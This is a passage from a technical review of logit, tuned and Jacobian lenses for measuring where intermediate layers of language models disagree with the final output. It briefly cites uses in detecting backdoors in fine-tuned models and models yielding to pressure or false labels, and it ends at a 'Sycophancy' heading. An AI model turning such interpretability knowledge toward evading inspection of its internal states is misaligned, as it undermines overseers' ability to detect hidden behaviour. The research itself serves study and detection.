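For a given vector at layer $l$, the ideal readout is the distribution $Q$ with the lowest average divergence, which is the average of the final distributions across all cases with that vector. Suppose the vector is the same in two equally common contexts, and the final distribution puts all its probability on Rome in one and on Paris in the other. The ideal readout gives each city 1/2, and the score is 1 bit in both contexts. The score here measures the layer's lack of the information needed to decide between the cities, rather than support for a rival answer.

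Training the tuned lens can also hide a real reversal. Suppose the later layers always reverse layer 20's preference between Paris and Rome, so that log-odds favouring one city become equal log-odds favouring the other. The logit lens would show this reversal on every prompt if it reads layer 20 correctly, but the tuned lens can learn to flip the sign, which makes the score zero. If the reversal happens on only one prompt in 1,000, flipping the sign would make the tuned lens wrong on the other 999, so it doesn't learn to do this and the exceptional prompt gets a high score. Training thus tends to remove disagreement that is regular and linearly predictable, and to preserve disagreement that is rare. This may even be an advantage for detecting unusual inputs, but it is a serious defect for describing how the model normally reaches its answers.

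Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports signs that the tuned lens anticipates the model's answer and misses intermediate information. The paper compares several lenses on prompts where the model has to work out an unstated intermediate concept. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The logit lens gave unreadable fragments below about 58% of the model's depth, then Mars and then red in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards. Across six sets of such prompts, the tuned lens recovered fewer of the intermediate concepts than the logit lens. It recovered almost none on two of the sets, but there the next token at the chosen position was only a period or a line break, which puts any readout of the next token at a disadvantage.

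*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for hidden backdoors in fine-tuned models, repeats the objection that the tuned lens's objective is correlational, not causal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. This objection matters less for a disagreement score than it first seems to. Mars was never a candidate for the next token, so a readout that omits it has not necessarily missed a rival answer. The more worrying possibility is that the model had not yet computed "red" at 38% of its depth and the lens predicted it from a general association. The score would then be close to zero even though the model's prediction was not yet settled at that layer.

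The first third of the model had a different problem. The learned matrix there was nearly the identity, and the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every input. When a readout hardly depends on the input, the score depends mostly on how common the model's predicted token is. If the lens gives "the" a probability of 1 in 20 and "Rome" 1 in 10,000 regardless of the text, the score is 4.3 bits when the model is certain of "the" and 13.3 bits when it is certain of "Rome". That difference doesn't measure conflict between layers. A simple control is a second lens trained with only the constant. If it gives nearly the same scores at a layer, the matrix contributes little there.

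Tuned lenses are trained to match the model's final output, but this training does not erase every difference between layers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes for which the correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. Tuned lenses trained in the standard way gave intermediate distributions that were closer to the correct ones than the model's final distribution was. A lens that only copied the final output could not do this. Later layers may distort a good intermediate estimate, or the lens may average over similar cases, and an average of noisy predictions is often closer to the truth than a typical one of them. Belrose and colleagues also found clear differences between the tuned lens's early and final readouts when the prompt contained false demonstrations.

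### Predictions of the model or products of the projection?

At the earliest layers, the tuned lens usually ranks very common tokens such as "the" first. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, interpret these as the model's own statistical guesses, made before it has used much of the context. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead. The interpretation therefore depends on the tuned lens, and Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens creates the pattern.

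One argument that the model itself favors common tokens in early layers rests on two observations. The same loss trains the tuned lens at every layer, yet common tokens dominate only in the early ones. The lens also gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final distribution does, so it does not inflate them. But both observations are compatible with the lens causing the effect. If a lens can extract nothing useful from a vector, it minimizes its loss by giving every token its average probability, which puts common tokens on top. It does better at later layers because their vectors contain more useful information. Training also rewards the lens for matching the average final distribution. The early preference for common tokens may therefore come from the lens and not the model.

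Gupta and colleagues also retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B after reducing the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top-1 token in the early layers. If the loss alone explained its high rank, we would expect it to have fallen much further, although related tokens may have kept it high.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't use a lens. They ran a model on a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", copied the vector from one layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. With an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. With a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens also gives an estimate of where this switch occurs, which is the first layer at which the valid options fill the top ranks. The estimate matched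 the experiment for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. It failed for Llama 3 8B, where the readout included "neutral", which was not an option, and sometimes an option in lower case. The rule counted only exact matches, so it placed the switch too late.

This is evidence that the lens tracks something real about the middle and later layers, particularly the point at which the set of likely answers becomes fixed. It is weaker evidence that the exact probabilities are right, and KL divergence depends on them. The Llama 3 result also shows that a readout can look unsettled because of a difference in spelling or a near-synonym.

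Other researchers are more cautious about such readouts. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, and uses the logit lens to look for intermediate results. It treats a successful readout as evidence that the vector contains a value in a readable form, and relies on interventions to test whether the model uses that value. A failed readout is also inconclusive. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that an attention head may add information that points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward block has processed it. Feed-forward blocks are non-linear, so an affine map cannot in general reproduce this step. The logit lens and the tuned lens would both miss the head's contribution, and the divergence would be high at a layer that already contained the information the model needed.

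The middle and later layers contain information that bears on the output, and interventions confirm that the model uses much of it. But the distribution over 50,000 or more tokens exists only after a lens converts the vector, and different lenses give different distributions for the same vector. Neither "the model's predictions" nor "artefacts" therefore fully describes the intermediate readouts. The divergence depends on both the model and the lens, so papers need to name both when they report a score.

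### Checks on newer models

Much of the evidence for the tuned lens comes from models released before 2024. Later comparisons differ on how much the choice of lens matters, partly because they measure different things.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) checks, at each step of a model's written reasoning, whether the intermediate readout already favours the correct answer. The logit lens and a tuned lens agreed on this yes-or-no question in at least 99.2% of cases across four combinations of model and benchmark. The paper concludes that the logit lens introduces no systematic bias, but its tuned lens was trained on only 30 calibration examples. A tuned lens uses an affine map, which has millions of entries for a current model. If the map starts as the identity, so little training may barely change it, and the two lenses would then agree because they are nearly the same. The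 yes-or-no comparison also leaves out most of what affects a KL divergence.

The same paper compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a 2024 method that inserts the vector into a second run of a model with a different prompt and reads what the model writes next. The two agreed on only about 75% of steps. In nearly all the rest, Patchscopes indicated the correct answer and the logit lens did not, which the paper interprets as a sign that the lens misses some of the model's information. However, agreement was just as low at the last layer, where the logit lens matched the model's actual output token more than 99% of the time, so the lens misreading the next token cannot explain the disagreement there. Patchscopes apparently extracts something broader, perhaps what the model could write about the vector when prompted.

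*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream, and tests whether a lens can read the answer from the layers. On the Llama and Mistral models, a restricted tuned lens put the right token among its top ten slightly less often than the logit lens did. The restricted lens could only rescale and shift each entry of the residual stream vector, without mixing entries, so it could not correct a rotation of the coordinates. The result is therefore not evidence against the full tuned lens.

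*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2023 method exactly to three models that answer questions about images: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. The researchers asked the models whether an object was in the picture and tracked the probability of "yes" through the layers. This probability fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before it converged. The readout switched between "yes" and "no" more often when the researchers added noise to the image and when the object was inconspicuous.

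The readout responds to the image in an orderly way, which shows that it contains real information about the input. It is less certain that each switch between "yes" and "no" reflects a change in the model's own answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained the lenses on text alone, and each layer's map has its own errors. When "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, a small error can change which one leads. Difficult images make near-ties more common, so the number of switches would rise with noise even if the model's own state changed smoothly.

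### Lenses built for other purposes

The best known of the newer methods is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of training a map to match the output, it measures how a small change to the vector at layer $l$ and position $t$ changes the last layer's vector at that position and all later ones, and averages over many texts:

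$$J_l=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],\qquad \text{readout}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

If $J_l$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. Anthropic used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but as few as ten sequences were enough to recover intermediate concepts better than the two older lenses. The tuned lens needs far more text. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as a drawback and proposes the Geometric Lens as an alternative.

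Causal and correlational lenses are more closely related than the terms suggest. If the vectors at a layer followed a Gaussian distribution, then by Stein's lemma the average derivative would equal the matrix that best predicts the last layer's vector in the least-squares sense. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) mentions recent work that analyses the lens in this way. However, real vectors are not Gaussian, and unlike the correlational lens, the Jacobian lens has no constant term and includes later positions.

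The Jacobian lens is a poor choice for measuring divergence from the final distribution. In Anthropic's comparison, its readout was further from the model's next-token distribution than even the logit lens's through most of the network, and the tuned lens's readout was closest at every depth. Anthropic considers this intended, because the lens is meant to show what the model could say at some point, not what it will say next. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to compare how models recognize danger, warns against reading its output as a next-token prediction. A high KL divergence between this readout and the final distribution may only mean that the model is representing a concept for later use.

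The same difference may explain the negative result in the post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, which reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Any test that rewards predicting the next token would favour the logit lens. Another possible explanation is that the Jacobian lens works less well on small, old models than on the Claude models for which Anthropic developed it.

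The Jacobian lens is more useful for examining a case that another score has flagged. In Anthropic's experiments on prompts with several reasoning steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction for the same concept. Swapping one concept for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the final answer more often. Suppose a tuned lens shows Paris ahead of Rome at layer 20. A researcher can remove the Jacobian lens's direction for Paris at that layer and run the remaining layers. If the final distribution hardly changes, Paris's lead probably contributed little to the model's answer.

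## How layers normally refine a prediction

On ordinary text, an intermediate distribution nearly always differs from the final one, often by a lot, because the remaining layers have not yet contributed. A large divergence is therefore evidence of disagreement only if it is larger than usual for that layer and kind of token. Several research groups have measured what is usual, mostly to learn how much of its depth a model really uses.

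### The divergence curve

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B while the model processed ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They computed the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, and counted how many of the five most probable tokens the two shared. Near the middle of the model, the divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise.

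*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) identifies the layer at which the divergence drops below half of its maximum, for twelve Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three tasks. (This is Yi Hu, not the author of *Dancing Tokens*.) In 35 of the 36 combinations, this happened between 75% and 95% of the way through the layers. The overlap in the top five tokens first exceeded 30% later still, 86% to 97% of the way through. In these models, a divergence of at least half the maximum is therefore normal after three quarters of the layers have run.

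The remaining combination, a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, shows a weakness of the measure. The divergence fell below half its maximum at the second of 28 layers, although the same model took 75% and 89% of its layers to do so on the other two tasks. A spike at the bottom of the network probably raised the maximum so much that the divergence easily fell below half of it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is somewhat unstable. Comparing each layer's divergence with its typical value on normal text would avoid this problem.

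*From Words to Amino Acids* found the same decline in every family of protein models it tested, including models that generate a whole sequence by gradual denoising instead of one token at a time. In those models, the top prediction was often fixed well before the last layer, and the later layers mainly adjusted the confidence in it.

The curve alone cannot show why the divergence is high in the first half of the layers. The model may not have computed its prediction yet, or the logit lens may decode the vectors inaccurately. Separating these explanations requires experiments that do not use a lens.

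### Evidence from skipping layers

Csordás and colleagues ran such an experiment. They processed a text normally, then processed it again with one layer $s$ skipped, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. For each later layer $l$, they measured how much its own contribution changed:

$$\frac{\lVert F_l(h_{l-1})-F_l(\bar h_{l-1})\rVert}{\lVert F_l(h_{l-1})\rVert},$$

where $\bar h_{l-1}$ is the vector that reaches layer $l$ in the second run. They took the maximum over all positions and texts, since a layer might matter only on rare occasions.

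Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The layers in the second half are therefore important to the output but depend little on each other's results.

In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on later positions. Layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The architecture accounts for part of this decline, because a layer's output reaches later positions only through the attention blocks of higher layers. A layer near the top therefore has few ways to influence them, and the last layer has none. But the architecture doesn't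 explain why the influence drops so sharply around the middle.

Before the middle of the model, a layer's update tends to point against the existing vector, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. After the middle, it tends to point along the vector and strengthen it. At about the same depth, the updates also become smaller relative to the vector, until they grow again in the last few layers.

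Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model refines the probability distribution for the current token. Their experiments support the claim about the current token, but they do not show that the later layers keep the answer that was already leading. A late layer that replaced Paris with Rome as the leading answer would also have a large effect on the current output and little effect on later positions, so "refinement" in this sense can include complete reversals.

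The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models than in Llama 3.1. Qwen 3 32B was an outlier. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and it began to combine information across positions only around layer 40. Instruction tuning hardly changed the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Early guesses and their revision

Gupta and colleagues describe the normal process as "guess-then-refine". They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had four models predict the next token, and used the tuned lens to track the top-1 token through the layers. In Pythia 6.9B, this token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases at the first layer, but in only about a third of cases at the final layer.

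Later layers change most of these early guesses. In Pythia 6.9B, about 80% of first-layer guesses from the ten most frequent tokens differed from the final top-1 token, as did close to 100% of those from outside the hundred most frequent. Llama 3 8B gave similar results, and in both models guesses from later layers changed less often. The 20% of frequent-token guesses that matched the final token do not necessarily reflect an early decision, since a readout that always gives "the" will sometimes match too.

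A detector that counted every change of the top-1 token as disagreement would flag most tokens. Counting only changes in the later layers helps, but on questions with fixed answer options, the leading answer normally changes there too. Gupta and colleagues tracked the options on four such tasks. In roughly the first half of the model, the valid options moved into the top ranks, and the remaining layers determined which one ranked first. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, the leading option in Pythia 6.9B kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

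These preferences could be mistaken for disagreement between layers. Suppose the model labels a film review "negative" after "positive" was the more probable label for twenty layers. The model may have processed evidence for both labels, or "positive" may have been its default before it used any information from the review. One can estimate the default by averaging each option's probability at each layer over many questions, including some where that option is wrong.

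### Differences between tokens

The depth at which a prediction emerges depends strongly on what the model is predicting. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final top token first. The table gives approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers.

| Predicted token | First layer at which it ranks first |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
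| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 |
| Answer to a factual question, one token long | 15 |
| Three-token answer: first token | 27 |
| Three-token answer: second token | 20 |
| Three-token answer: third token | 12 |

The words in the first two rows come from Wikipedia passages and the answers come from factual prompts, so comparisons between the two groups are not very informative. Within the factual prompts, the first token of a long answer takes the most layers to reach first place. Once the model has written "New", it needs much less computation to continue with "York City". A token could reach first place and then lose it, but using the last layer at which it took first place gave similar results.

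The factual results cover only answers the model got right. Among these, long answers took more layers on average than one-token answers, but Gupta and colleagues did not find this difference among wrong answers. A baseline built from correct answers may therefore not describe wrong ones.

Rare tokens also emerge in later layers than common ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found this in all five Pythia models it tested. The delay could be an artifact of the logit lens, so the paper repeated the measurement with tuned lenses. The delay persisted, at 0.73 to 1.25 times its original size. However, those lenses were trained on random token sequences, which have little in common with the text a model normally processes, so the check is weaker than it looks.

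Surprisingly, harder problems do not seem to shift the curve. Csordás and colleagues compared competition maths problems of different difficulty, and questions that take different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples of each. They found that the layers influencing later positions were no further up the model for harder problems. Hu and colleagues also found little difference between everyday reasoning, grade-school maths and competition maths, or between ordinary models and versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

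This can be compatible with the large differences between tokens because it is an average over the text. The solution to a hard problem uses mostly the same common words and symbols as the solution to an easy one, so the average can stay the same even if a few decisive tokens take longer. If this explanation is right, a baseline for individual tokens needs to account for the type of token more than for the difficulty of the task.

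### When the top token settles in recent models

In November 2026, Hu measured settling depth in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each model continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, always choosing the most probable token. A token counted as settled once the logit lens's top-1 token no longer changed. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers.

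In most of these models, the top-1 token thus often changes in late layers. The strict rule contributes to this, because a single switch in a late layer resets the settling depth, however small the change in probability. Suppose the second-to-last layer gives "large" a probability of 0.41 and "big" 0.40, and the last layer swaps the two values. The token settles only at the last layer, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.0002 nats.

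The comparison between models is less certain. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the six without training after pretraining, and it tends to repeat itself when it always picks the most probable token. In one run it used only 45 distinct tokens in 2,048 tokens of output. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may have made Llama's tokens settle earlier. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B was the most repetitive model on one of the nine prompts and its tokens still settled latest overall.

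Hu also tracked the entropy of the intermediate distributions. It first rose with depth and then fell, mostly in the middle layers, before the top-1 token had settled. Hu proposes that the distribution first narrows to a few candidates, then the top-1 token becomes fixed, and then the lower ranks settle. Because Hu saved only the top 256 tokens at each layer, the entropy values cannot exceed about 5.5 nats and understate how spread out the early predictions are.

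In these models, the distribution normally narrows before the final answer becomes the most likely candidate. For some tokens, the readout will therefore disagree with the final layer for several layers, even though nothing unusual is happening. Low entropy at an intermediate layer suggests that the layer supports a specific answer, but that answer may not be the final one. An average entropy curve doesn't show how often the readout favours a different candidate with high confidence.

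### Names, dates and DoLa

Late divergence is especially common when the model has to recall a fact. Chuang and colleagues showed this in 2023 by testing LLaMA-7B on the question of who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. For the tokens of "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the JSD between each earlier layer's distribution and the final one stayed very high into the upper layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, it was very small from the middle layers on.

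They then checked the pattern on about 3,250 passages in which people had marked the names. For each token, they found which of the even-numbered layers and the input vector had the largest JSD from the final layer. It was the input vector for 76% of tokens outside names, but for only 36% of name tokens. For 59% of name tokens the largest divergence was in the upper half of the model, and for 25% it was at layer 30 of 32. These figures are only a rough guide, because when several layers are close to the JSD's upper limit, tiny differences determine which one has the largest divergence.

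Chuang and colleagues suggest that the upper layers are adding factual knowledge. But names also tend to consist of rare tokens, which emerge late anyway. The phrase "Nobel Prize", copied from the question, is uncommon but still settled early, which is some evidence that rarity is not the only cause. The most important factor may be how easily the model can predict the token from the context. Even this has exceptions, such as the repeated word "plasma" in GPT-2, which ranked low until the last few layers.

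Their decoding method, DoLa, relies on this late change. For each token, it subtracts the most divergent candidate layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's, which favours tokens that gained probability after that candidate layer. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible, because otherwise a nearly impossible token could be chosen just because its probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million. On open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the LLaMA models' combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 percentage points.

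Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* that the rule chose layer 16, the lowest candidate, in more than 80% of cases on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B. The normal curve explains this well, because if the divergence tends to fall with depth, the largest value in any range of layers will usually be at the first one.

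The most divergent layer is not necessarily the most useful one. Sakai and colleagues instead tried selecting the layer whose attention was concentrated on the fewest earlier tokens, and the selected layers ranged from 22 to 30. On a TruthfulQA score that credits several correct answers, LLaMA-7B scored 36.5 with this method and 30.5 with the most divergent layer. It did slightly worse on the score that counts a single best answer, and the multiple-answer score changed by at most 1.3 points for the five other models in the main comparison. Chuang and colleagues had found that always using layer 30 in LLaMA-7B gave a multiple-answer score of 40.0, compared with 32.1 for their rule of choosing the most divergent layer. On two reasoning tasks, though, their rule beat a fixed layer in seven of eight comparisons.

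A disagreement score that takes the maximum over a range of layers has the same problem, and can miss a smaller but more unusual divergence in a higher layer. Subtracting each layer's normal value before taking the maximum would reduce the problem.

### Late changes in confidence

The last layer can also change the distribution considerably while barely changing the ranking of the tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced part of this effect to "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward block. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed vector, scaled by the unit's activity, to the residual stream. Entropy neurons add large vectors in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream.

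These neurons have little direct effect on the logits, but they increase the size of the vector. The final normalization then divides everything by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together. If they shrink by a factor $c$, the probabilities become

$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/c}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/c}}.$$

The distribution is flatter than before, but the order of the tokens is the same.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization's divisor held constant. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters from several families,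 including Pythia, Gemma and Llama 2.

The resulting divergence can be much larger than the divergence from a real change in the top-1 token. Suppose the second-to-last layer gives three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the last layer halves all the logits. The final probabilities are then about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. The KL divergence, with the final distribution as the first argument, is 0.22 nats. This is nearly a thousand times the value for the swap between "large" and "big", even though the top-1 token stays the same.

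A second group, the token frequency neurons, raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the output towards or away from the token frequencies in text, which the model defaults to when uncertain. Unlike a uniform rescaling, it can also reorder tokens. If a rare name is only just ahead of "the", a small shift towards common tokens is enough to put "the" first.

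Stolfo and colleagues found in a case study that entropy neurons also lower the model's confidence when a passage repeats earlier text. They interpret this as hedging, because a model that confidently predicts a repetition incurs a high loss when the text continues differently. When the repetition does continue, the second-to-last layer can therefore give the right token a higher probability than the final layer does, and the score will show a divergence even though both layers predict the same token.

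## When a divergence counts as disagreement

A divergence counts as disagreement only when an earlier layer supports a specific answer and later layers replace it with a different one. Later layers can also make the leading answer more probable, find an answer where there was none, or replace a default such as "the" with a word that fits the context. These changes are refinement, and they too can cause a divergence that is unusually large for its layer and type of token.

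Two answers are rivals only if they cannot both be right. "Rome" and "Paris" are rivals after "The Colosseum is in the city of", but "big" and "large" usually are not rivals. KL divergence treats both pairs the same way because it compares tokens rather than meanings.

### Sharpening and reversal

Suppose an earlier layer gives three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the final distribution gives them (0.9, 0.07, 0.03). The same token leads in both, and the later layers have only sharpened the prediction. With the final distribution as the first argument, the divergence is

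$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.07\ln\frac{0.07}{0.3}+0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.2}\approx 0.37\text{ nats}.$$

Now suppose the earlier layer gives (0.35, 0.6, 0.05) and the final distribution is (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). The first two tokens have changed places, but the divergence is much smaller:

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.35}+0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.6}\approx 0.13\text{ nats}.$$

Any threshold low enough to catch this reversal would also flag the sharpening.

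One way to tell them apart is to remove the part of the divergence that a change of confidence can explain. Raise every probability of the earlier distribution $Q$ to a power $\beta$, rescale the results to sum to one, and choose the $\beta$ that brings the result closest to the final distribution $P$:

$$\min_{\beta\ge 0} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,Q^{(\beta)}\big),\qquad Q^{(\beta)}(v)=\frac{Q(v)^{\beta}}{\sum_w Q(w)^{\beta}}.$$

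This is the same as changing the temperature to $1/\beta$. A $\beta$ above 1 sharpens the distribution and a $\beta$ between 0 and 1 flattens it, but neither changes the order of the tokens. The formula excludes negative values because they would reverse that order and could hide a reversal between the layers. For the sharpening example, the best $\beta$ is about 4.4, which leaves a divergence of about 0.01 nats. For the reversal example, it is about 0.67, which leaves 0.11 nats. The table includes two more cases.

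| Change from earlier to final distribution | KL divergence | Left after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Mild reversal: (0.35, 0.6, 0.05) to (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Undecided layer: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Confident reversal of two tokens: (0.02, 0.98) to (0.98, 0.02) | 3.74 | 0.60 |

The split is an illustration, not an established method, and the last two rows show its weaknesses. Rescaling cannot change a uniform distribution, so an undecided layer keeps its whole score although no answer was replaced. A confident reversal loses most of its score, because flattening the earlier distribution to one half each brings it much closer to the final one. Any divergence left after rescaling shows that something other than confidence changed, but checking whether a rival token was ahead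 requires looking at its log-odds. In the mild reversal, the log-odds of the second token over the first go from 0.54 to −0.54. In the sharpening example, they are negative from the start.

### What a claim of disagreement needs

The rival answer should be specific to the prompt, not a default that leads on most similar prompts. It also needs a substantial probability and a clear lead, because a small readout error can change which answer ranks first in a near-tie.

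A lead that lasts for several layers is more convincing than one that appears at a single layer. However, neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and a lens that favours a token at one layer often favours it at the next. A lead across ten consecutive layers is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent observations would be.

A matched control prompt solves part of this problem. It contains the same question in the same format and leaves out only the feature that supposedly causes the conflict, such as a user's mistaken opinion. A lens bias unrelated to that feature should affect both prompts alike. But the two prompts can produce different results even when the layers agree within each prompt. For example, every layer from the middle onwards could favour the right answer on the control prompt and the wrong answer on the test prompt.

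Finally, an intervention has to confirm that the model uses what the readout shows. The usual one is activation patching. A researcher saves a vector from one layer while the model runs on the control prompt, then substitutes it for the vector at the same layer in a run on the test prompt. If the final answer moves towards the control's answer, the difference between the two vectors matters for the output. Patching randomly chosen parts of the model shows how much of this shift any replacement would cause.

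*Not Just RLHF* (2026) uses patching and the logit lens to study how models give in to pressure when several of them work together. In its worked example, the correct option is D, and under pressure option A first overtakes D in the readout at layer 17, which the paper calls the onset layer. Patching in the layer-16 vector from a run without pressure raises the probability of D again. The pressure had therefore already changed the vector at layer 16, which shows that a readout can flip at a later layer than the one where the cause lies.

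The direction of a causal effect also helps show whether two layers disagree. If an earlier layer's prediction competes with the final answer, suppressing it should make the final answer more likely, or have no effect if the later layers compute the answer independently. If suppressing it makes the final answer less likely, the earlier prediction was probably a step towards that answer.

### False demonstrations

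In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. The example labels were all correct in one version of the prompt and wrong in a consistent way in the other. For instance, every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Across fourteen datasets, they used the logit lens to measure how accurately each layer classified the new item.

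In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and false labels. A gap appeared between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Setting the output of every layer after the sixteenth to zero raised average accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it with correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing just the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) in those layers had almost the same effect, while removing just the feed-forward blocks had almost none.

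Halawi and colleagues suspected heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels, so they removed the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on a toy dataset. This narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by an average of 38.9% on the fourteen real datasets, while removing five random heads barely narrowed it. On the toy data, the selected heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets. This is strong causal evidence that components in the later layers copy the false labels.

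The evidence that the middle layers supported the correct answer is weaker. For tasks with two classes, Halawi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right label's probability was above its own median over the dataset. This corrects for a general preference for one label, but the right label could count as the prediction even if it was not the more probable one. An average accuracy of 47.7% also suggests that many of the intermediate predictions were wrong. Stopping early helped much less in the two other models for which they tabulate the benefit. It raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 on each accuracy. Stopping at the layer where the curves separate also often helped when the labels were correct, so accuracy can fall in the late layers even when the prompt is not misleading.

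Another check supports their interpretation. In a dataset of film reviews, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The middle layers classified the reviews better than chance with the original labels but not with the letters. These layers therefore seem to use the ordinary meaning of the labels, as expected if the false examples had not yet taken effect.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens is too unreliable. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy with false labels peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. Training the lens may not have removed this difference between layers because long runs of systematically false examples are rare in ordinary text.

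Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports a more extreme version. Liu labelled all eight examples "cat" and then asked about an animal that was clearly a dog, using prompts with a balanced mixture of labels as the control. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly every item at layers 9 to 11 with both kinds of prompt. By layer 14, it did so for 0% of items with the uniform labels and 49% with the balanced ones.

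Here the right answer leads in the middle of the model, which is closer to the definition of disagreement. But the control also lost half of its correct answers, so part of the late change was not caused by the misleading labels. Liu also scored only the items whose answer was "dog", so a readout biased toward "dog" at the middle layers would reach 100% with both prompts, whatever the animal. The matched control rules out this bias as the cause of the difference between the prompts in later layers, but not as the cause of the shared 100%. Swapping the labels, so that every example was labelled "dog" and the animal was a cat, produced the same collapse in the final output. Measuring the readout at layers 9 to 11 with the labels swapped would test for the bias.

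The patching results do not depend on a lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the outputs of three attention blocks with those from a control prompt that asked the same question. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control's 0.443. This closed 98% of the gap, compared with an average of 18% across all 560 possible sets of three layers. Removing the heads that pushed most strongly towards "cat" did not bring "dog" back. The uniform labels evidently act through many heads, none of which is indispensable.

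### Sycophancy

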